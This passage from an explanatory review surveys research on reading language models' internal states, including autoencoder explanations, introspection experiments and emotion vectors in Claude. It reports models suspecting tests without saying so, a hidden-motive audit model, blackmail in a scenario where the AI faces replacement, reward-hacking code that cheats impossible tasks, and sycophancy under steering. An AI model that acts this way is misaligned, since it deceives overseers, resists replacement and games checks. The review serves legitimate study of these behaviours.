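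These percentages are not probabilities that the model assigns to being tested. If each explanation had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 50 explanations would produce at least one false alarm in about 5% of conversations. The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model's own writing revealed, because 50 points are a small part of a long reply.

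Nobody can check directly what Claude suspects, so the team changed the situation and predicted how its suspicions should change. Rewriting the tests to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it the same in all eleven evaluations. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of being tested moved the measure in the expected direction. The first check is close to what Davidson recommended, because the team assumed that the model is sensible enough to be less suspicious of a realistic prompt and interpreted its states accordingly.

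Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive, much like the model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The agents could find the motive without seeing any of the model's training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. A sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help. But when agents could search only the data from the model's first stage of training, ordinary searching worked well and the new tool added nothing. That data included invented documents about the biases the model had learned to exploit in systems that score models' answers.

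### True explanations and useful ones

The explanations also contain many false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several points in a text. The rate of false claims about the text hardly changed during training, even as reconstruction improved.

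Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the explanations are true. If the verbaliser always wrote "Spain" when the activation concerned France, and "France" when it concerned Spain, the reconstructor would learn to switch them back, and reconstruction would be as good as before. Translating the explanations into another language wouldn't expose the error either. Patel and Pavlick's experiment with rotated colours allowed a similar switch.

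*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports something close to this in experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The autoencoder's initial summaries consisted entirely of implausible statements. After training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as one that had started from plausible summaries, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) concludes that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly, just as the nickname "Tiny" can pick out an enormous man. Results from a similar tool, which Chalnev developed independently, also suggest this. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the tool's explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, but simple linear probes were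 better at classifying the same activations.

This criticism applies to using reconstruction to test whether an explanation is true. It doesn't undermine the Russian example, which the training data confirmed, or the edited reward, which changed the model's choices. But those checks support only the explanations the team examined, and an unchecked explanation of another activation may still be false.

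Researchers have begun to change how the verbaliser is trained. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, model the range of activations that would fit an explanation, instead of predicting a single one, and use this model to train the verbaliser. They report that this limits the growth of unsupported claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also reduced false claims, and let the tool use activations from several layers and positions. They found that long training could make the tool worse at some auditing tasks. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses stories built from templates, so that researchers know exactly what each activation should contain and can check every claim.

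By Chalmers's standards, these autoencoders come closer to a thought log than any of the methods he reviewed. They produce sentences without needing a list of propositions chosen in advance, and the sentences sometimes describe what the model expects or suspects. But they don't reliably separate beliefs from goals, and they are slow, since describing each activation takes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every position in a text longer than about ten thousand tokens.

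The larger problem is that researchers can easily check only claims about the text the model has read, while a thought log is supposed to record what the model thinks about that text. Anthropic's announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) nevertheless described activations as numbers that "encode Claude's thoughts".

### Belief, acceptance and behaviour

The philosophers Friedman and Duede (2026) object to the starting point of this whole line of research. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, they argue that internal methods cannot yet distinguish between attitudes that differ mainly in how they affect behavior across situations. Their main example is Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and *accepting* it. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. In court, she would say much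 the same things either way. But acceptance depends on what is at stake, so she might not leave the client alone with her savings, whereas a belief should stay the same across settings and change with the evidence.

A state that a probe finds could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief to a fair degree and still be an acceptance. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to study behaviour first, varying the situation systematically, and to use internal methods second. They would change a model's training and standing instructions, the kinds of prompts it receives, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. They borrow an argument from the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues, who doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather, because people have to see birds flying before they can ask what feathers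 contribute.

A good test of any thought log is whether it can distinguish belief from acceptance. The test doesn't show that probes are the wrong tool, because researchers could run a probe in all of these situations and see whether its reading changes with the evidence or with the stakes. Experiments so far haven't done this. Friedman and Duede say that designing suitable data would be a research task in itself, but their list of variations would help.

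They also recognise that studying behaviour first has a weakness, because a model may act differently when it detects that someone is watching. In seven of the evaluations that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied, Claude's activations suggested some suspicion that it was being tested, although its writing never mentioned a test. Someone who studied only Claude's behaviour in those evaluations could have mistaken how it acts when it suspects a test for how it acts in general.

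### More than one correct log

A system might also have no single correct thought log. Suppose a chess program gives up its queen. An interpreter could say that it wants to win and judges the sacrifice to be sound, or that it wants to lose and judges the move to be a blunder. More games would probably rule out one of these interpretations, but W. V. Quine and Davidson argued that several incompatible interpretations can fit even all the possible evidence. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a conference abstract, applies this argument to Chalmers's project and concludes that a log's contents may depend on the interpreter's choices, even if the interpreter knows how the system works inside.

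This did not greatly trouble Davidson. He compared rival interpretations to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which use different numbers to record the same facts. Two logs that led to the same predictions in every situation would be equally useful to an engineer.

It is more worrying when two interpretations fit everything observed so far but predict different behavior in the future. For example, a model that wants to help its users and one that wants their approval may give the same answers until the truth is unwelcome. There is a fact about what the model would do then, and better evidence could reveal it. Evidence from inside the model is especially valuable here, because researchers may not want to wait for a situation in which the predictions differ.

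### Whose beliefs?

Lewis's entries are all about Karl, but it is less clear who or what a language model's log would be about. In 2023 Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed that a chatbot is best understood as playing a role. They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. But if the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. The model had apparently not settled on an object at the start, as an honest human player would, and was only playing the part of someone who had.

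An accurate log of that game would contain no entry for a chosen object, even though the character claims to have chosen one. For other entries, the log would need to record whose thought it was. The probes that picked up Alice's opinion about film reviews show how easily a method can read the wrong person's beliefs. Similarly, when an explanation of Claude's activations mentions a scenario "designed to manipulate me", the suspicion may belong only to the assistant that Claude is portraying. Researchers could test this by having the model write the part of a trusting character in the same scenario. If the signs of suspicion remained, they would belong to something more lasting than the character.

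Role-play may also explain why a model's apparent beliefs and goals change so much when the prompt changes slightly. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) think this may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They consider what two kinds of theory imply about this instability.

For an interpretationist such as Dennett or Davidson, whether a model has beliefs and desires depends on whether attributing them best explains what it does. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models meet this standard. They find some support in how models adjust their strategies in bargaining games, and in coding agents that divide a large job into steps, run tests and revise their plans when something fails. But an agent's goals come from a user's instructions, and its behaviour reflects a mixture of influences from training and prompts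 that may not form a coherent set of desires.

Representationalists such as Fodor and Dretske require internal states that represent the world and have the right causal role. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models have such representations, but much less that the representations play this role, since a state that guides behaviour under one prompt but not another may not be a belief. They still expect this version of the question to be easier to answer. Researchers have less evidence about the behaviour of language models than about that of people, but they have complete access to the models' internals.

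Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two explanations for the instability. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that the agent playing chess today has no interest in yesterday's poem. Or a single lasting goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain why the model says different things to different people. A reliable thought log could help decide between them. If the second explanation is right, the same goal should appear in the log for conversations about chess and about poetry, and weakening it should change the model's behaviour in both.

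## Introspection: testing whether models can report their own states

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations from outside. Asking the model what it is thinking would be simpler, but its answer may have little to do with its activations. Language models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts and feelings, so they can write convincing accounts of an inner life whether or not those accounts match anything inside them.

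### Accuracy and privileged access

In 2022 two teams tested whether models could at least report how much they knew. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would get a question right before answering it, and Stephanie Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to put its confidence into words. Both teams had some success, which they measured mainly by calibration. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it says it is 80% sure.

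However, a model can be well calibrated without examining its own states. It could learn that language models usually know the capitals of countries and rarely know the birthplaces of medieval bishops. Anyone who knew this rule could predict from the question whether the model would answer correctly.

Philosophers distinguish this kind of inference from *privileged access*, a way of knowing your own mental states that isn't available to other people. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You can tell that you are hungry without watching yourself open the fridge, while other people have to infer it from what you do and say.

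People may have less introspective access than they think. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to memorise pairs of words, some of which influenced a later choice. People who had memorised "ocean" and "moon", for example, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent, but few realised why. Nisbett and Wilson also asked outsiders to guess which pairs would have an effect. The outsiders' guesses matched what the subjects believed about themselves, but neither matched the real effects. The subjects had apparently explained their own behaviour with the same common-sense theory a stranger would use.

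In 2023 the philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish proposed a definition of introspection broad enough to cover animals and machines: a system introspects if it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. Robert Long applied this definition to language models. According to *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025), Long assumed that the models' reports about themselves were unreliable, because training rewards them for reproducing human text. But he thought their ability to model their own uncertainty was a rudimentary form of introspection, and he suggested training them to predict their internal states.

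### A second model as the outsider

Long also co-wrote *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether models have privileged access to their own states. The test assumes that a model with such access should predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on that behaviour.

Binder and colleagues first recorded how the language model Llama 70B responded to many prompts, then trained it to answer questions about those responses. For example, if Llama completes "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the question might be what the second letter of its response would be, and the right answer is "u". Llama couldn't succeed by completing the prompt as usual, and it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers also trained GPT-4o on the same questions and answers about Llama, and tested both models on types of prompt they had left out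 of the training. They then repeated the experiment with the roles reversed.

| Model whose behaviour is in question | Its own predictions (% correct) | The other model's predictions (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o | 49.4 | 36.6 |

GPT-4o is the more capable model, so ability can't explain why Llama predicted its own behaviour better than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama hardly improved after 10,000 examples, so more examples didn't close the gap. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude's responses, without telling it anything about its new behaviour. On prompts where its responses had changed, GPT-4o's predictions about itself matched the new responses 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%.

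The ability was narrow. Before the special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. They couldn't predict properties of long responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", which was one of the few things in the study that a user might want to know. Llama predicted its own behavior on this question correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time.

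Binder and colleagues suspect that a model simulates the start of its response and uses that to predict the property it was asked about. This would explain why the model does poorly when the response is long. It would also let the model predict its own behavior better than outsiders can, even if it could not observe its own states, much as you can find out whether a joke would make you laugh by imagining someone telling it.

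The advantage might also come from similarity, since Llama resembles itself more than any other model does. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controls for this while comparing models' stated judgements about grammar with the probabilities they assign to sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than the similarity between models would predict. Those models weren't trained in self-prediction, so the result doesn't refute Binder's, but it suggests that models don't have this kind of self-knowledge by default.

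### Guessing one's own temperature

Comșa and Shanahan questioned whether introspection requires privileged access, since on some philosophical accounts people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's, by interpreting behavior. They therefore proposed a "lightweight" definition, under which a model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process connects the state to the report.

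Comșa and Shanahan tested two cases on Google's Gemini models. In the first, Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and described how it had done so. The description falsely claimed that it had read the poem aloud several times, and Comșa and Shanahan attributed the whole description to imitation of human writers. In the second, they asked about the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. At a low temperature, Gemini wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth", described the sentence as plain and factual, and reported that its temperature was low. At a high temperature, it wrote something much stranger and reported that its temperature was high. Comșa and Shanahan counted this second case as introspection because the temperature had influenced the sentence and the sentence had influenced the report.

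Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, replied with a counterexample. Suppose someone takes your temperature while you sleep and shows you the thermometer when you wake up. If you then correctly report that you have a fever, you meet the lightweight definition, even though anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

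The condition about computation is needed because researchers can read every activation in a neural network and, with enough work, could find out anything about its states. A model's access to its own states is therefore never private in principle, unlike the access people are often thought to have to their own pain.

Song and colleagues then repeated the temperature experiment with four newer models. When they asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting. Models judged their own temperature no better than they judged other models', and no better than chance.

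### Injecting a thought

These experiments tested knowledge about behaviour and settings. To test reports about a model's current state, researchers need to know what that state is. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, solved this problem at Anthropic by putting a known state into the model. He required a report to meet four criteria:

| Criterion | Example of a report that fails |
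|---|---|
| Accuracy: the report is true | A model claims knowledge it doesn't have |
| Grounding: a different state would have led to a different report | A model says it is a transformer because training taught it to say so |
| Internality: the model doesn't infer the state from its own output | A model notices it is obsessed with bread after writing about bread for several sentences |
| Metacognitive representation: the model registers the state as its own state before reporting it | A model starts a sentence with "I am thinking about" and ends it with "love" only because an injection makes that word likely |

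Lindsey obtained a vector for bread by recording a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activations for other words. He told the model that he would inject a "thought" in half of the trials, asked whether it detected one and what it was about, and steered the model with the vector. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before naming the concept, since it could otherwise have inferred the injection from its own words.

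At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. The publicly released versions of Claude gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. A "yes" from such a model is therefore much more informative than a "no". If half of all trials contain an injection, and a model reports 20% of injections and gives no false alarms, then a "no" lowers the chance of an injection only from 50% to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5), or about 44%.

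Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable models in the study, did best, but among the others performance was only slightly related to capability. Some versions trained not to refuse requests gave many false alarms. Models trained only to predict text, and not yet to act as assistants, did no better than chance. The explanation in the prompt also mattered. When Lindsey simply asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", only two of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the concept.

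Another experiment was closer to ordinary use. Lindsey forced the model to answer a question with an irrelevant word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually said the word was an accident, but it was more likely to say the word was intentional if Lindsey had also injected the vector for "bread" into its activations before that word. This is good evidence that the model's answer drew on its earlier activations and not just on whether the word fitted the conversation. But the model also invented reasons for its supposed choice, as Nisbett and Wilson's subjects had.

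### Noticing something without knowing what

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both detected the injection and named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, asked whether a single ability explains both. A model might identify the concept and detect that it doesn't belong. Or it might detect only that something is wrong and then output the most probable word, which will often be correct because the injection is still raising that word's probability.

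Wrong guesses help decide between these explanations. A model with some access to the injected concept should make related mistakes, such as guessing "cake" when the concept is bread, whereas a model without access should make the same guesses whatever the concept is. Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen detected up to 54% of injections, depending on the layer, but named the right concept at most 14% of the time. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%.

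They then tried to change one ability, noticing the injection or naming its concept, without changing the other. Before asking about the injection, they made the model say the concept word, such as "Bread", where it would normally have said "Ok". This improved naming more than noticing at every layer. At one layer, correct naming in Qwen rose from 6.1% to 23.8%, while the largest improvement in noticing at any layer was 11.4 percentage points. In another experiment, they stopped the injection just before Qwen began to respond. Qwen noticed injections about as often as before, but for injections in later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Correct naming therefore seems to depend largely on the injection continuing during the response.

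Lederman and Mahowald also withdrew one of their earlier conclusions. At some layers, a model with an injection was much more likely to report one in itself than in another model, and they had taken this as evidence of direct access to its own states. But the question about the other model used a longer prompt, and when they asked the model about itself in a similarly long prompt, it reported injections just as rarely as it had for the other model. Injections also made Qwen more likely to agree with false claims. At one layer and strength, it answered in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, though it reported injections more often.

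### A circuit that stops the model from saying no

A model might also report an injection because the injected vector happens to push it towards answering "yes". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, 2026) investigated this in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. For 23.3% of the sampled pairs of easily noticed concepts, the model noticed an injection of the difference between the two concepts' vectors and also an injection of the opposite vector. Both injections could not have worked if a single direction were responsible.

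Macar and colleagues then used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders, to trace how the model reaches its answer. Some features in later layers, which they call gates, are active by default and push the model to answer "No". An injection activates a very large number of features in the layers just after it. These "evidence carriers" each contribute a little evidence that something is unusual, and they suppress the gates so that the model can answer "Yes". When the researchers reset the main gates to their normal activity during an injection, the share of injections the model detected fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' activity from a run with an injection into a run without one, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Resetting the gates reduced the model's ability to name the concept much less, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's separation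 between detecting an injection and naming the concept.

The circuit also suggests that "content-agnostic" needs qualifying, since the content of an injection affects whether the model detects it. Some evidence carriers respond to specific topics, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, and the model detected "trees" in 97% of trials but "monuments" in none. The gates, however, seem to receive little more than the total evidence that something is unusual.

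The ability appeared during the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In another open model, OLMo, it emerged when developers trained the model to prefer good answers to bad ones, but not when they trained it on good answers alone. Other training seems to hide the ability. Removing the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, though it also raised false alarms from zero to 7.3%. The 20% that Lindsey measured may therefore reflect what Claude is willing to say as well as what it can detect.

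### Knowing a state or reacting to it

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that injection experiments test privileged access but argue that introspection also requires a representation that is *about* another of the model's states. Every computation in a language model uses its internal states, yet nobody says that a model introspects when it classifies a film review as positive. A simple program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations get too large could detect injections reliably without representing anything about itself.

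Singh and colleagues also added a condition that Lindsey's experiment lacked, in which ordinary text in the prompt pushed models strongly towards a concept without directly altering their activations. In Lindsey's trials, only an injection made the model's state unusual, so "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" were true on the same occasions. In the new condition, four open models often reported an injection, even after instructions to distinguish injections from the effects of the prompt.

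This shows that the models can't identify the cause of the unusual state, but introspection may not require that. A person who feels dizzy may not know whether a drug or an illness is the cause but still knows that they feel dizzy. The objection about representation is harder to answer, because Gemma's gates could be a complicated version of the program that reacts to large activations. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports evidence that, before answering, models process information about an altered state and regulate whether to express it. The paper interprets this as a functional kind of metacognition. This evidence makes the simple program a worse comparison, though a system can regulate a signal without representing what the signal is about.

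### What the word still suggests

The distinction between privileged access and inference led directly to better experiments. Because of it, Binder and colleagues used a second model, and Song and colleagues had a reason to reject a correct report that anyone could have made. Without it, researchers might still be treating good calibration as self-knowledge. But the philosophers' original distinction did not separate noticing a state from knowing its content, so Lederman and Mahowald had to add that separation, with help from psychology.

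"Introspection" still suggests more than any of these tests measure. In ordinary use, it means a general ability to attend to one's own thoughts. Binder's models predicted single words or letters, which Lindsey suggests calling "self-modelling". Lindsey's own models detected an artificial disturbance that never occurs in normal use, and he thinks the simplest explanation of his results is a collection of separate, narrow mechanisms. The word also suggests consciousness, partly because many researchers treat the ability to report a state as a mark of conscious access to it. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* imagines a person with "introspective blindsight", who reliably guesses what is going on in their own mind without experiencing it, and doubts that this would be introspection. *Missing the Subject* argues that lightweight definitions don't pick out introspection as a distinct ability.

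*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026) tested whether models report an injected state of pain. The state changed a model's behaviour, and researchers could decode it where the model formed its answer and train the model to name it without error. But without that training, the model reported pain no more often than in matched control conditions, apart from one difference of 2.2 percentage points. A model that can report an injected thought about bread may therefore fail to report a state that matters much more, and the lack of a report would be poor evidence that the state is absent.

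## Functional emotions and a global workspace in Claude

Researchers who inject "pain" into a model and find that its behaviour changes still need a reason to call the injected state pain. *Functionalism* provides one because it defines pain by its causal role: injury usually causes it, and it causes distress, a wish for it to stop and efforts to protect the injured part. Hilary Putnam, who developed functionalism in the 1960s, argued that an octopus could be in pain even though its nervous system is very unlike ours. On this view, a machine could in principle be in pain too.

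Critics reply that a state might play this role without feeling like anything. In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block introduced terms for this distinction. A state is *access conscious* if it is available for reasoning and for directly controlling action and speech. It is *phenomenally conscious* if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with toothache. Block worried that neuroscientists who asked people what they had seen were mistaking access for experience. He thought people might have experiences they cannot report, perhaps because they forget them too quickly. Others, including Dennett, think access is all there is to consciousness.

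Block's distinction lets researchers describe what a state does while leaving open whether it feels like anything. Functionalism alone doesn't justify leaving that open, because a functionalist about feelings holds that a state with exactly the role of fear *is* fear, feeling included. For a functionalist, the only open question is how closely the state's role matches that of fear.

### Vectors for 171 emotions

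In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) use "functional emotions" to mean behaviour that resembles that of a person with an emotion and depends on the model's internal representation of that emotion. They add that functional emotions do not imply any subjective experience.

The researchers started with 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 one-paragraph stories about a character feeling that emotion, twelve on each of 100 topics. The researchers recorded the model's activations on the stories at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. The vector for "afraid" is the average activation over the "afraid" stories minus the average over all the emotions. They also removed from the vectors the directions along which activations varied most on emotionally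 neutral text.

Barenholtz could identify many emotions in similar stories from static word vectors, so success on stories alone would show little. The result of another test is harder to explain by vocabulary. A user writes that they feel great because they have just taken some Tylenol and their pain is gone, and only one digit of the dose changes between versions. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was 8,000 milligrams, which is dangerous, than when it was 1,000. The difference appeared mainly in later layers.

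The vectors track whichever emotion matters most for the words the model is reading or about to write, rather than keeping a running record of how anyone feels. In eight conversations where the user's mood differed from the mood expected in the reply, the vectors' activity at the end of the user's message was only weakly correlated with their activity just before the reply (r = 0.11). Activity just before the reply was much more strongly correlated with activity during the reply (r = 0.87).

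Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting emotional state. They trained a probe on dialogues in which some characters hid their emotions or talked about something else. The probe did well on new dialogues of the same kind, but it was barely active on ordinary documents, and the passages that activated it most had little emotional content.

New vectors made from dialogues formed two nearly perpendicular sets, one for the emotions of whoever was speaking and one for the emotions of the other person. The results were similar whether the speakers were a human and an AI assistant or "Person 1" and "Person 2".

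### What steering with emotions did

To measure Claude's preferences, the researchers had it choose between activities in every ordered pair from a list of 64, and converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (r = 0.71). Adding that vector while Claude read an activity's description raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Under the usual Elo formula, a 212-point gain raises an activity's chance of being chosen over one that had the same score from 50% to 77%.

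This is weak evidence about Claude's own mood. The researchers added the vector to the words describing the activity, so they may only have made the activity seem more pleasant.

The researchers then steered Claude during the blackmail test, in which an AI that is about to be replaced learns of an executive's affair. They used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version suspected a test too often to blackmail anyone. They also tested *reward hacking*, meaning code that passes the tests without doing the job. In one task, Claude had to write code that added up long lists of numbers impossibly fast. The numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced, so Claude could cheat by using a formula that fails on other lists. The steering strength was 0.05, as a fraction of the activations' usual length.

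| Behaviour | Vector | Steered away (%) | Unsteered (%) | Steered towards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, one scenario | Desperate | 0 | 22 | 72 |
| Blackmail, one scenario | Calm | 66 | 22 | 0 |
| Cheating on the list task | Desperate | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Cheating on the list task | Calm | 100 | 30 | 0 |

Across seven impossible programming tasks, increasing the strength of "desperate" from −0.1 to +0.1 raised the cheating rate from about 5% to about 70%.

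Steering Claude towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so unpleasant emotions do not always make it behave worse. Strong anger also reduced blackmail, but only because Claude told the whole company about the affair and had nothing left to threaten the executive with.

Claude cheated more on the list task when steered towards "desperate", but its writing showed no clear sign of desperation, so someone reading the transcript would have missed the cause. Steering away from "calm" was easier to spot, because Claude began to write things like "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."

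Steering Claude towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, while steering it away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, Claude normally suggested that they were remembering the paintings that seemed to come true and forgetting the ones that didn't, but when steered towards "loving", it told them not to fear their gift.

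### Whose desperation?

People can think about fear without being afraid, for example while reading a thriller. Similarly, the "afraid" vector is active when Claude reads about a frightened character, so its activity alone shows only that Claude is representing the concept. But the same vehicle, with the same content, can have more than one role. The vector helps Claude predict what a frightened person in a text will say, and it can also influence what Claude does when writing as the Assistant, the character it was trained to play.

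Fear in people influences choices, but it also responds to danger to oneself, draws attention to that danger and usually lasts until the danger has passed. The steering experiments show that the vectors influence choices, but the search for a lasting state found nothing convincing. A language model can access its earlier activations, which may partly serve the purpose of a lasting state. The vectors still fill only part of the role of an emotion, so a functionalist could accept every result in the study and deny that Claude is ever afraid.

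It is also unclear whose emotion this would be. A novelist can invent a desperate man and choose desperate actions for him without feeling desperate. If chatbots are playing a role, as Shanahan and colleagues proposed, any desperation may belong to the character. Sofroniew and colleagues object to calling this "just" character simulation, because the model does its work by playing the Assistant, so whatever drives the character also drives the model's behavior. That gives engineers a good reason to care about the vectors, but it does not show whose state the desperation is, since a novelist who sent the desperate man's threats would do real harm without sharing his feelings.

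The blackmail experiment cannot settle this either, because the researchers steered throughout the scenario, including while Claude read the emails. In the transcript they analysed, the "desperate" vector became much more active when the executive begged a colleague to keep the affair secret. Steering may therefore have made the executive seem more desperate and easier to blackmail, as well as affecting the Assistant. Steering only while the Assistant considers its own options would separate these effects. Researchers could also have Claude write lines for a desperate character and then make an unrelated decision as the Assistant. If the desperation affected that decision, it would not be limited to the character.

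### Global workspace theory

An emotion vector can change Claude's behavior without the emotion appearing in anything Claude writes. For information to be access conscious in Block's sense, it must also be available for report and reasoning. In July 2026, another team at Anthropic argued that Claude has a small set of representations that are available for both, and that they resemble what some neuroscientists call a global workspace (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

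The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that run in parallel, mostly unconsciously and without access to each other's results. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all these processes. That is why you can describe a face you have consciously seen, remember it and use it to decide what to do, whereas the adjustments that keep you upright stay within the system that makes them. The workspace holds very little at once, so information competes to enter it.

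The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version of global workspace theory in which neurons with long connections across the brain broadcast information. Dehaene and Naccache describe the evidence in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of three responses that Anthropic invited. When a stimulus is barely strong enough to notice, brain activity either spreads widely and persists or dies away after about a quarter of a second. They call the first outcome *ignition*.

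### How the Jacobian lens works

People can usually put their conscious thoughts into words, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for representations that make Claude likely to say a particular word, immediately or later. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, has three steps.

They begin with the activations **h** at one layer and one position in a text, and calculate how a tiny change to each number in **h** would change the activations at the end of the network, both at that position and at later ones. A table of such effects is called a Jacobian. They then average these tables over many positions in 1,000 texts, which gives one matrix for each layer, J. To read a new set of activations, they multiply it by J and apply the model's own final step, which gives every word or part of a word in its vocabulary a score:

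scores = W · norm(J**h**)

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, and W is the matrix the model normally uses to choose its next word.

Suppose a layer has two units with activations (1, 3). At the end of the network, the first unit favours the word "spider" and the second favours "eight". If the layers in between swap the two activations, then J**h** = (3, 1), and the lens correctly ranks "spider" first. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J, so it would rank "eight" first.

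The averaging matters because a representation can have unusual effects in a single text. For example, a representation of France may lead the model to answer "Paris" to a question about capitals and "euro" to a question about money. Its average effect across texts is a better guide to what it represents.

The lens gives each word its own direction. There are more words than dimensions, so any activations can be written as a combination of these directions. The team therefore defines the *J-space* as the combinations that use only a few directions, usually no more than 25, all with positive weights. Less than a tenth of the variation in Claude's activations lies in the J-space.

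### Which properties of a workspace they found

The researchers tested verbal report by asking Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Before Claude answered, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens's list. When they replaced the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction, Claude said rugby.

They tested reasoning with prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appeared in the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these replacements produced the predicted answer 70% of the time on Sonnet 4.5.

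The lens selects directions for their effect on words, so it is unsurprising that these directions have some influence on what Claude says. A fairer test starts with vectors found by another method. Gurnee and colleagues averaged Claude's activations on prompts about each concept, split each average into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and made the exchange with each part separately.

| What they exchanged | New word among the top five reports (%) | New answer in two-step reasoning (%) |
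|---|---|---|
| Directions from the lens | 88 | 60 |
| Part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59 | 61 |
| The remainder | 5 | 28 |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space activity held fixed | 0 | 6 |

The best evidence that the J-space is special is the large effect of the part of the vectors inside it. That part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation in the vectors for report and 10% to 15% in those for reasoning.

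Claude could also partly control the contents of the J-space. While it copied a sentence about a painting, telling it to concentrate on citrus fruits made "orange" appear there, and telling it to work out 3² − 2 made "nine" appear, then "seven" in later layers. Telling Claude to ignore something made it less prominent than telling Claude to think about it, but more prominent than not mentioning it.

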